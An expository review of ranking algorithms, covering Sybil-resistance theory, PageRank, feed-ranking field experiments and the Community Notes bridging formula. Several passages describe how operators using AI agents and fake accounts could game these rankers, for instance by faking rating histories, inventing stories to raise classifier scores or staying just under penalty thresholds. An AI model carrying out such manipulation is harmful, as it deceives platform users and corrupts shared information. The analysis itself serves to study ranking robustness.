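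Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied systems that score accounts from a network of ratings or transactions. A system is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the accounts' names. They proved that no useful symmetric system can be safe from Sybil accounts, which are fake accounts controlled by one attacker. The attacker can build a complete fake copy of the network, in which a fake account has the same position as the most respected real one. Because the pattern is the same, the fake account must get the same score.

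*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about ranking web pages. Suppose a ranker receives two identical copies of a network, one real and one made by a spammer. Under any formula, at least one copy gets half or more of the total rank. That copy could be the fake, which would give the spammer at least half of the total without taking over any real pages. With nine fake copies and a formula that treats all ten alike, the spammer gets 90%.

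A ranking can resist fake accounts and pages by starting from a trusted set of accounts or pages that the attacker cannot have created or taken over. PageRank, the formula behind Google's early search results, is an example. It scores a page by how often a reader would land on it by clicking links at random and sometimes jumping to a new page. In the original version, jumps were equally likely to land on any page, so a spammer could catch a growing share of them by adding pages. If all jumps go to a trusted page instead, the reader can reach the spammer's pages only through links from real pages, so the spammer has to take over some real pages.

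Farach-Colton and colleagues prove a limit on what a spammer can gain by taking over a real page. The spammer can trap readers in a loop of fake pages, but only until their next jump. If readers jump 15% of the time, they stay for 6.7 steps on average. A page that had 0.1% of all visits can therefore bring the spammer at most about 0.67%, however many fake pages they add.

Cheng and Friedman found a similar escape in systems that score everyone from the viewpoint of one account. Suppose each rating is a pipe, and an account's score is the most water that could flow to it from the trusted account. An attacker's fakes can't outscore the attacker, because all their water comes through the attacker's own pipes. But *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that each fake may still score as highly as the attacker. A thousand such fakes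 would together have a thousand times the attacker's score, which is a serious flaw if scores serve as votes. The platform could instead measure the flow to all voters at once, so that the pipes from real people limit the fakes' combined score. The attacker would then have to fool more real people to gain more votes.

Stannat and colleagues also corrected a later impossibility result. Seuken and Parkes had argued in 2011 that any reputation system with three reasonable properties lets attackers gain infinitely more than they contribute. Their proof counted the attacker's contribution as zero, although the attacker had first done some real work. The result doesn't hold once that work is included, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. Systems without a trusted viewpoint are still open to the copying attack, but a system with one can aim for the more modest goal of requiring unlimited contributions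 for unlimited gains.

### What a trusted set costs

The safest ranking gives points only to trusted pages. Spammers can't gain from it, but it can't compare any other pages. Spreading rank outwards from one trusted page helps with this, but exaggerates that page's importance. If 15% of the steps in the random walk that sets the ranking are jumps to the trusted page, that page gets at least 15% of the total rank. In a network of a million pages that all link to one another, that is at least 150,000 times an equal share. In other networks, the pages near it gain too.

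Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce this distortion by computing a separate ranking from each of several trusted pages and keeping each page's lowest score. A page with an inflated score in one ranking will usually have an ordinary one in another. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018), another version of the work, reports that Google used this method. The method makes spamming somewhat easier, since the guaranteed resistance with ten trusted pages can be up to about 30 times weaker than with one. Accuracy is also guaranteed only for networks in which a reader following links at random quickly gets everywhere, so a community with few links to the outside may get a poor ranking.

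Newcomers are also at a disadvantage because nobody in the trusted set has endorsed them yet, directly or through others, and nobody can tell from the network alone whether a new account belongs to an honest beginner or a spammer. Someone must also choose the trusted set, and that choice decides which communities start near the top. An account could qualify through a checked identity or a payment instead of fame, because the proof rules out only rankings based entirely on things that a spammer can copy for free.

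### How far this applies to bridging

Bridging avoids the simplest attack because it doesn't just add up approvals. A thousand approvals from accounts that always agree with one another add little to a note's score, since the accounts' shared viewpoint already explains those approvals. But the platform still has to work out who usually disagrees with whom. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes how the core of X's system infers each rater's viewpoint from the pattern of ratings.

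An operator could build accounts that imitate the rating histories of real contributors in both camps, then have them all approve the same note. The ratings alone would not distinguish these accounts from people who really disagree. The theorems above are about networks of links and don't strictly cover tables of ratings, but the copying argument applies to any score that depends on ratings alone. Tests described later measure how much an attacker gains in practice.

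It is also unclear what a bridging score guarantees when everyone is honest. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues write in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the methods used for notes have had practical success but "lack formal theoretical guarantees". Laprevotte repeated the point in November 2026. For example, nobody has proved that a note can never pass if a certain share of raters strongly dislike it.

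Chooi and colleagues suggest a rule with such a guarantee, based on a 1981 idea called the proportional veto core. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives. A group with 30% of the people must prefer more than 70% of the alternatives, and a group with 5% must prefer more than 95%. Suppose a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. A minority of 5% could block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99%. Under a majority vote, the insult could win if slightly more than half preferred it. The platform only needs a sample of people's preferences, though halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions.

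This guarantee protects minorities but makes power depend on the number of accounts again. An operator with 30% of the accounts would get the blocking power of a 30% group. If the alternatives are whatever users post, the operator could also flood the pool with posts that its own accounts prefer, and then a much smaller group could block what others wrote. Chooi and colleagues say that the pool must be broadly acceptable to the voters, which is hard to ensure when agents fill it.

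Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if, compared with each of at least five notes that X has already published, its support is at least as strong and its opposition is no stronger. Under this rule, an extra favourable rating never removes a note, whereas under X's current rule a mildly favourable rating can count against one. A published note also keeps its backing from those earlier notes after any single hostile rating. The proofs assume that raters' inferred positions stay fixed, so they don't cover an operator who builds up false histories before the system sets those positions. In tests, the proposed rule made coordinated suppression harder but promotion easier. It also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because ratings from people with no inferred position don't count.

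### What the models leave out

None of these models covers an operator who uses agents both to write posts and to fake votes. The creator models assume that all reactions come from real readers, and the Sybil results cover fake accounts and links but not posts. An operator could write a fairly good post and supply its first few votes, and the feedback that Germano and colleagues describe might then move it up the ranking through genuine clicks. None of these models predicts how few fake votes would be enough.

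In most of the models, the platform also follows one fixed rule, whereas real platforms delete accounts and change their formulas. Farach-Colton and colleagues come closest to modeling such responses. Their ranker can watch particular pages more closely, which makes them harder for a spammer to take over, and their method calculates which pages a spammer would gain most from.

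## Field experiments that changed what people see in their feeds

Field experiments measure how readers react to a ranking, which the models above assume. The experiments change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same. Platforms ran most of the early experiments themselves. Outside researchers now usually ask volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts a feed before it reaches the screen and can reorder, remove or add posts.

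Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. Researchers ask people to rate each group on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed in February 2023. Their browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. At the same time, the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about these tweets in random order.

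The ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Among political tweets, 62% expressed anger in the ranked feed and 52% in the chronological feed. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading the ranking's choices, by 0.17 standard deviations.

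Overall, participants liked the tweets the ranking chose only slightly better than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06), and they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political posts at least, time spent did not reliably show what people said they wanted.

People answered right after reading each tweet, so the results don't show whether their feelings lasted. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. When GPT-4 labeled the tweets' content, the results were similar, which makes it less likely that readers' politics distorted their judgments.

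### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. Participants had said, for each of about twenty tweets, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers scored yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, and filled each person's simulated feed with the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

The feed ranked by stated preference was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement feed. But it was calmer mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets that attacked the other side stayed about as common, and participants' feelings towards the two parties did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Ranking by stated preference may therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

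The researchers seemed to fix much of this by picking tweets without hostility towards the other side when several had the same score. The adjusted feed contained far less hostile content and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. The scale had only three steps, so ties were common, and a platform could use them to favour civil posts without overriding anyone's answer.

The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. People might welcome respectful posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them. The one-sidedness may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own racial or religious group. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study couldn't measure whether people would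 have kept coming back to it.

The 715-user study of X supports the idea that clicks and stated values diverge. The published version, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values.

Survey answers are still scarce, which is the practical obstacle. In earlier work, Milli and others developed one way round this, using the few answers available to interpret the much larger number of clicks. If people who linger on a certain kind of post usually say they don't want more of it, the ranking stops counting time spent on those posts in their favour.

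### Switching the whole algorithm off

The largest experiments run with a platform's help took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both, gave some users a chronological feed. Others saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, no reshared posts, or no political advertisements. The changes did not detectably affect polarisation or other political attitudes, but the chronological feed made people use the platforms less.

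Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the normal feed, so the study compared the chronological feed with one that had less misinformation than usual. This criticism matters more for the study's findings on misinformation than for those on attitudes.

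Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues offer another explanation for the null results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% had used "For You" and 24% had used "Following".

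Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of people who had been using it, as in the Meta study. But switching it on for people who had used the chronological feed shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

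The researchers think the difference comes from which accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those accounts after switching back to chronological order. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched.

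The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for each effect. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways that a survey misses. If the explanation is right, trials of better rankings face the same problem, because an engagement algorithm has already shaped their participants' follow lists.

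### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts in X's ranking. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

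The study, later published in *Science*, ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with no changes to feeds for the first three. In one experiment (727 people), the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants, and the typical person had 22 posts moved a day. In the other (529 people), it added about five hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds for half of the participants.

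People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American attitudes. The margins of error are wide, though. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect might be almost nothing. A fluke is less likely because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

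Pushing hostile posts down also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but this effect had disappeared by the survey the day after the study. The researchers didn't test whether the warmer feelings lasted any longer.

The study found no significant change in how much people used X, which is weak evidence that a platform could make the change without losing engagement. People in the reduced-hostility group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The study was too small to distinguish losses of that size from chance. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, which supports the researchers' view that any loss would be small.

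### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest and broadest of these experiments, tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Three came from a competition among researchers, with expert judges helping to choose the winners, and the team added two of its own. The final sample was 9,386 American adults, with roughly 1,300 to 1,450 people on each ranking and about 2,700 in a control group. The extension sent the top posts of each feed, usually 50, to a server, which returned the altered list after half a second.

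The five rankings were:

- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by their wording. A Google classifier called Perspective scored each text for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the ranking used the average.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same average but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar features.
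- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts with posts that defied expectations, such as a Republican-leaning figure supporting abortion rights.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, matched to topics the user had already seen, up to 15% of the feed.

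The first two have misleading names, because they reward polite and thoughtful language regardless of who approves of it. Only Diverse Approval resembles bridging in the sense of approval from opposing camps, and it relied on a model's predictions of that approval. Unlike Community Notes, none of the five used ratings from people who disagree with each other.

The second ranking's formula was

score = B − ½P − ½T

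where B is the average of the six good qualities, P covers manipulative persuasion such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T covers toxicity such as insults and threats. Suppose an angry but heartfelt post has B = 0.5, P = 0.4 and T = 0.6, while a plain post has B = 0.2 and zero for the others. The first ranking puts the angry post on top, by 0.5 to 0.2. The second puts the plain post on top, because the angry one scores 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.

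Across all five rankings, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the distribution down by about one percentile. The index combines the thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 points and shrank by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare that drop to the rise in polarisation over two and a half years.

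This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The result for the index is statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and it was one of ten main outcomes the team had planned to examine. The 1.5-point change is not significant at the 5% level on its own. Part of that change came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so it is not directly comparable with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, which measured only warmth towards the other party.

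In the table, negative numbers in the first column mean less polarisation, and negative numbers in the second mean worse experiences. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
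| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

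Rewarding constructive language had a significant effect on polarisation only when combined with a penalty for toxic language. This is only weak evidence that the penalty was responsible, because the two rankings' results were not significantly different from each other. Piccardi and colleagues' results also suggest that the penalty matters, since their extension pushed hostile posts down too.

Diverse Approval had the smallest effect, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The team had not systematically checked the language model's predictions of what each party would like. For the first two weeks, a bug left the feed unchanged for anyone who visited X through its old twitter.com address. The margin of error includes both an effect as large as that of Add News and a slight increase in polarisation.

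The effects on time look small in minutes, but participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser that the researchers could see. The reported changes amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed need not conflict with a platform's business, but losing 7% of users' time on Facebook would be serious for a company that sells advertising.

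The combined figures for time may describe only two of the five rankings. They match the paper's separate estimate for the two wording-based rankings to within 0.001 of a minute, and the five separate effects on X average +0.13 minutes, well below the reported +0.32. This may be because the statistical model dates the control group's start to the launch of those two rankings, a month before the others, which may have left the other three without matching controls. The claim that users spent more time on X doesn't hold for every ranking, since Diverse Approval cut time there by about 17%.

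People reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and the researchers suspect that negative news or unwelcome opinions put people off. Challenging Stereotypes also increased the time people spent on X even though they reported worse experiences, which is another reason not to treat time spent as a measure of value.

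Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant overall effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

The experiment ran for six months, but participants had altered feeds for only three to four months before the last survey in mid-January. The wording-based rankings started in early September 2024, the others in early October, and the ones that inserted posts reached Facebook only on 21 October. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though the treated and control groups completed surveys at similar rates. Participants also had unaltered feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

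### Limiting the most extreme posters

Browser extensions let experimenters rework only what a platform sends them, but Bluesky, a social network with an open design, lets outsiders build whole feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, published in *Nature* in 2026. A team led by the psychologist William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", lowered the rank of accounts that post very often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

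The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. This agrees with Milli and colleagues' audit, and here the researchers had written the ranking themselves, so they knew exactly how it worked. Users of the engagement feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party.

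The diversified feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. The diversified feed was designed to show less toxicity, so the first result partly just confirms that it worked as built. The enjoyment result is more informative because it is evidence against the idea that people need outrage to like a feed. But Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to a site where supporters of the two parties interact more often.

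### What platforms have learned

Companies have run far more ranking tests than academics, but they publish few of them. A 2025 review by Cunningham and colleagues, *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, collects lessons from industry. Stray and colleagues use it to explain why a new ranking changes people's answers about recent experiences on a platform more readily than their broader attitudes. Their own results fit this pattern, with a larger and more certain effect on reported experience than on polarisation. An experiment that finds no change in attitudes may therefore still have changed how people feel about their feeds.

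Industry experience also suggests that users take about three months to settle into a new ranking. Of the experiments described here, only Meta's and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted that long. A week of data, as in Piccardi and colleagues' study, could reflect a temporary novelty effect or miss an effect that develops slowly.

Some platforms have already used signals other than engagement. According to a leaked document that Stray and colleagues cite, Meta used approval from diverse groups to help rank comments. In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the model's prediction of replies had been the biggest cause of "ragebait", posts written to make people angry, because angry replies led to more of the same. He said X had responded by boosting the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold. In Engadget's *Study finds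 X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter said their own feed suggested otherwise. Neither the company's account nor one person's feed is good evidence, and an outside audit before and after the change would be more convincing.

### What carries over to feeds full of agents

Most of these experiments measured feelings, such as warmth towards the other party, which don't show whether a feed is accurate. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge included a quiz in which people judged whether five recent headlines were true. None of its rankings significantly improved the scores, including the one that added reliable news.

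The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an exception. In its experiment, a ranking called the "intelligence algorithm" improved people's factual judgments compared with both random and engagement ranking. A bridging ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A platform that wants both accuracy and agreement may therefore need to rank for both, since increasing agreement may not improve accuracy.

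A larger limitation is that the people writing the posts had no reason to change what they wrote. Each experiment altered the feeds of at most a few thousand readers, too few for writers to notice. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to work better than their experiment did, because people who want an audience would start writing more constructively.

Some evidence suggests that rankings influence what people want to post. In four experiments with simulated feeds and 7,295 participants, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal partisan, moralising and emotional posts were, which was linked to stronger intentions to write such posts. A bridging ranking reduced these posts but made people underestimate how common some of them were. However, Brady's team found no significant change in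 what people posted on Bluesky over eight weeks. People may not act on these intentions, or the change may take longer than eight weeks.

Agents could also game a ranking by imitating the wording it rewards. Uprank Bridging gives a sixth of its weight to personal stories, and its classifier reads only the text, so an invented story counts as much as a true one. Classifiers can measure the wrong thing even when nobody is trying to fool them. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance too, but dropped that classifier because it mostly picked up the length of a comment, so an agent could have raised its score just by writing more. Agents could also get around penalties. Under Piccardi and colleagues' rule, a post with four of the eight hostile features moves down and a post with three does not, so an agent could tone a post down just enough to avoid the penalty.

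The three rankings that inserted posts would have been harder to exploit, but only because they drew on sources that the researchers had picked. Add News took posts from established outlets, so Sybil accounts could not have got in. This is the trusted set of the earlier theory, with the same disadvantage for newcomers. Diverse Approval also used a fixed list, mostly news organisations, civic groups and politicians. If a platform applied it to everyone's posts, an operator could ask the same kind of model to score drafts until one reached the required 3 out of 5 for both parties, without needing fake votes. The Bluesky feed that holds back frequent posters and X's rule on repeated posts are both vulnerable to Sybil accounts.

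## How a bridging score is calculated

In the field experiments, most rankings were based on how posts were worded, whereas Community Notes relies on people's ratings. Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging as anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, and stress that its goal is not to make everyone believe the same things. No platform can measure mutual understanding for every post, so bridging systems measure approval from opposing sides instead.

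### From Polis to Birdwatch

An early example is Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations that helped shape Taiwan's policy on ridesharing. Participants submit short comments and vote on each other's. The software groups voters with similar opinions and can rank comments by their support across all the groups.

Twitter started Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in January 2021 with a simpler rule. A note passed if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large enough group of like-minded raters could get a note through alone. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a group interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say they needed a method that was hard to manipulate even though its code and data were public. They spent a long time on variants of PageRank before choosing a bridging algorithm, which did best in their tests. It replaced the 84% rule on 28 February 2022.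 The term "bridging" came into use at about the same time, with Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022).

### Ways to measure agreement across a divide

The simplest method starts from groups the organisers already know. Remesh, another consultation platform, usually works this way, scoring a comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an overview from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, describes a series of online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used bridging to find common ground. The dialogues produced five demands, each with over 90% support on both sides.

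Polis infers groups from the votes, then multiplies the groups' approval rates together. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can favour different comments from Remesh's rule. Suppose a group of 70 and a group of 30 vote on two comments, and 60 people approve each one. The first comment has 60% approval in both groups, so Remesh scores it 0.60 and Polis 0.36. The second is approved by all 30 people in the small group and 30 of the 70 in the large one, so both score it about 0.43. Remesh therefore ranks the first comment higher, and Polis ranks the second higher.

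Both platforms rely on a single division of the participants, which may miss other important divides. Blair and colleagues propose dividing participants by their votes on each of the other comments in turn. They measure how well a comment does among people who approved of another comment, Y, and among those who didn't, then average the results over every Y. In their experiments, the resulting scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's were.

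Community Notes also infers viewpoints from past ratings, but it gives each rater a position on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into groups.

A classifier can also score the text alone, as in some of the feed experiments, so it works even for new posts that nobody has rated. But ICIP notes that it is not always possible to know why a classifier gave a particular score, which makes the method less suitable where people need to see that the process is fair.

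### The formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the core of the system. The software turns each rating into a number, with 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. It then tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The global average reflects how generous raters are overall. Leniency is how much more or less often than average a particular rater approves of notes. The last term, for viewpoint, is the product of the rater's position and the note's position. It raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The helpfulness score is the approval that the other terms can't explain.

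Online recommender systems have long used the same formula to predict what each customer will like, and the last term is valuable there because it captures personal taste. Community Notes uses that term only to separate taste from quality, then judges the note mainly by its helpfulness score, which is the same for everyone.

The software estimates all the terms from the ratings alone. It starts with rough values and adjusts them repeatedly to bring its predictions closer to the real ratings. People who rate the same notes the same way end up with similar positions.

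A note counts as Helpful if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, and as Not Helpful if the score is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between get the status Needs More Ratings. The current system also requires the note's position to be between −0.5 and +0.5, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). A later section describes the other models and safeguards X has added since 2022.

### A worked example

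In this example, ten raters have known positions, eight at +0.5 and two at −0.5. The global average and leniency add up to a baseline of 0.2 for each rater, and the calculation leaves out the penalties on large values, which the next part explains. All eight raters at +0.5 approve Note A, and neither of the other two does. Six of the eight approve Note B, and so does one of the two.

With the raters fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to ten points, with the raters' positions on the horizontal axis and their ratings on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's position. Its height at zero is the approval the model predicts from someone in the centre, and subtracting the baseline of 0.2 from that height gives the helpfulness score.

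| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the eight raters at +0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| Approval among the two raters at −0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Raw approval | 80% | 70% |
| Height of the line at zero | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| Note's position (slope) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

Note A has more approval overall, but its line is steep. The model attributes much of Note A's support to the viewpoint most of its raters share. Note B's line is nearly flat and is higher at the centre.

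Because the two camps are equally far from zero, the height at the centre is the average of their approval rates, however many people each camp has. A rater in the small camp therefore has four times as much influence as one in the large camp. If Note B's only supporter in the small camp rated it Not Helpful instead, the helpfulness score would fall by 0.25, to 0.175. If one of its six supporters in the large camp did so, the score would fall by only about 0.06, which would still take it below 0.40.

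The result also depends on where zero is. Suppose the eight raters were at +0.25 and the two at −0.75, so the camps are as far apart as before. Note A's line would now have a height of 0.75 at zero, which gives a helpfulness score of 0.55, well above 0.40, even though nobody in the smaller camp approved the note. The note would still fail the limit on position because its slope is 1, so a platform might want both tests.

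### What the penalties do

The real model has to work out the raters' positions and the notes' scores at the same time, which leaves room for more than one explanation. If twenty people all approve a note, the note may be excellent, or the twenty people may simply think alike. Wojcik and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty for large values. The software looks for the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

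sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared averages, leniency and helpfulness terms) + 0.03 × (sum of squared positions)

The penalty on helpfulness is five times as high as the one on positions. A helpfulness score of 0.4 adds 0.024 to the total, while a position of 0.4 adds only 0.0048. The fit therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, so a note gets a high helpfulness score only if people in different positions approve it. The team chose this because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

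Penalties also shrink the numbers in the example. With the raters' terms still fixed, Note A's helpfulness falls from 0.30 to about 0.299 and Note B's from 0.425 to about 0.417. The reductions can be larger in practice, because the software also estimates and penalises the raters' terms.

In the 2022 version, the calculation ran in these steps:

1. Drop notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
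2. Fit the formula and give each note a provisional status.
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched the provisional statuses less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes.
4. Fit the formula again on the remaining ratings and assign the final statuses.

The third step removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. To stop people from copying the result, it checked only ratings made before a note could have received a status. It was meant to exclude careless raters, but it can also exclude people who thoughtfully disagree with the consensus. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once ideology is accounted for, the model gives all remaining raters equal influence, so careful raters get no extra weight.

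### The 2022 test

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter compared the new method with the 84% rule before adopting it. In December 2021, they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet on its own, and others saw it with a note. The 38 notes in the survey came from those that at least one of eight ranking methods had placed in its top fifth.

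People who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, which was no better than the average for notes chosen by any of the methods. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points higher for helpfulness than notes chosen by the simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points higher.

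The 41% is probably too high, because the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly luck. In April 2022 they surveyed another 15,935 people and found an effect of 26%. The notes in that survey had to meet a lower standard than notes shown on Twitter, which may explain some of the drop. The survey included only notes that the bridging algorithm had scored highly, so the team could not use it to confirm the algorithm's advantage over the 84% rule.

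Nearly 80% of Democrats found the bridging notes somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In a live experiment on Twitter, users who saw a note on a tweet were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. The experiment didn't compare different ways of choosing notes.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared notes from the eight months before the switch from majority rule to bridging with notes from the seven months after it. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so the early evidence that bridging chooses better notes is encouraging but thin. The bridging algorithm also gave a status to a smaller share of notes than the majority rule did.

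The same study found that raters became less divided into two camps after the switch, although the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.32 to 0.39. It could not rule out other causes, because the pool of contributors was growing at the time. Some of the change may come from the penalties, which Andreou and Sirivianos show pull raters with few ratings towards zero, making the population look less divided. However, Bertani and colleagues found a similar change when they included only people who had contributed in both periods.

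### What the score measures

A high helpfulness score means that people on both sides of the main divide approved a note more than their leniency and viewpoints would predict. It does not mean that anyone established the note was true. Baxter and colleagues argue that notes with high scores do tend to be true, because people who have often disagreed tend to approve the same note only when it is very accurate. They give the example of a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years ago and not the current conflict, which people can check whatever their politics.

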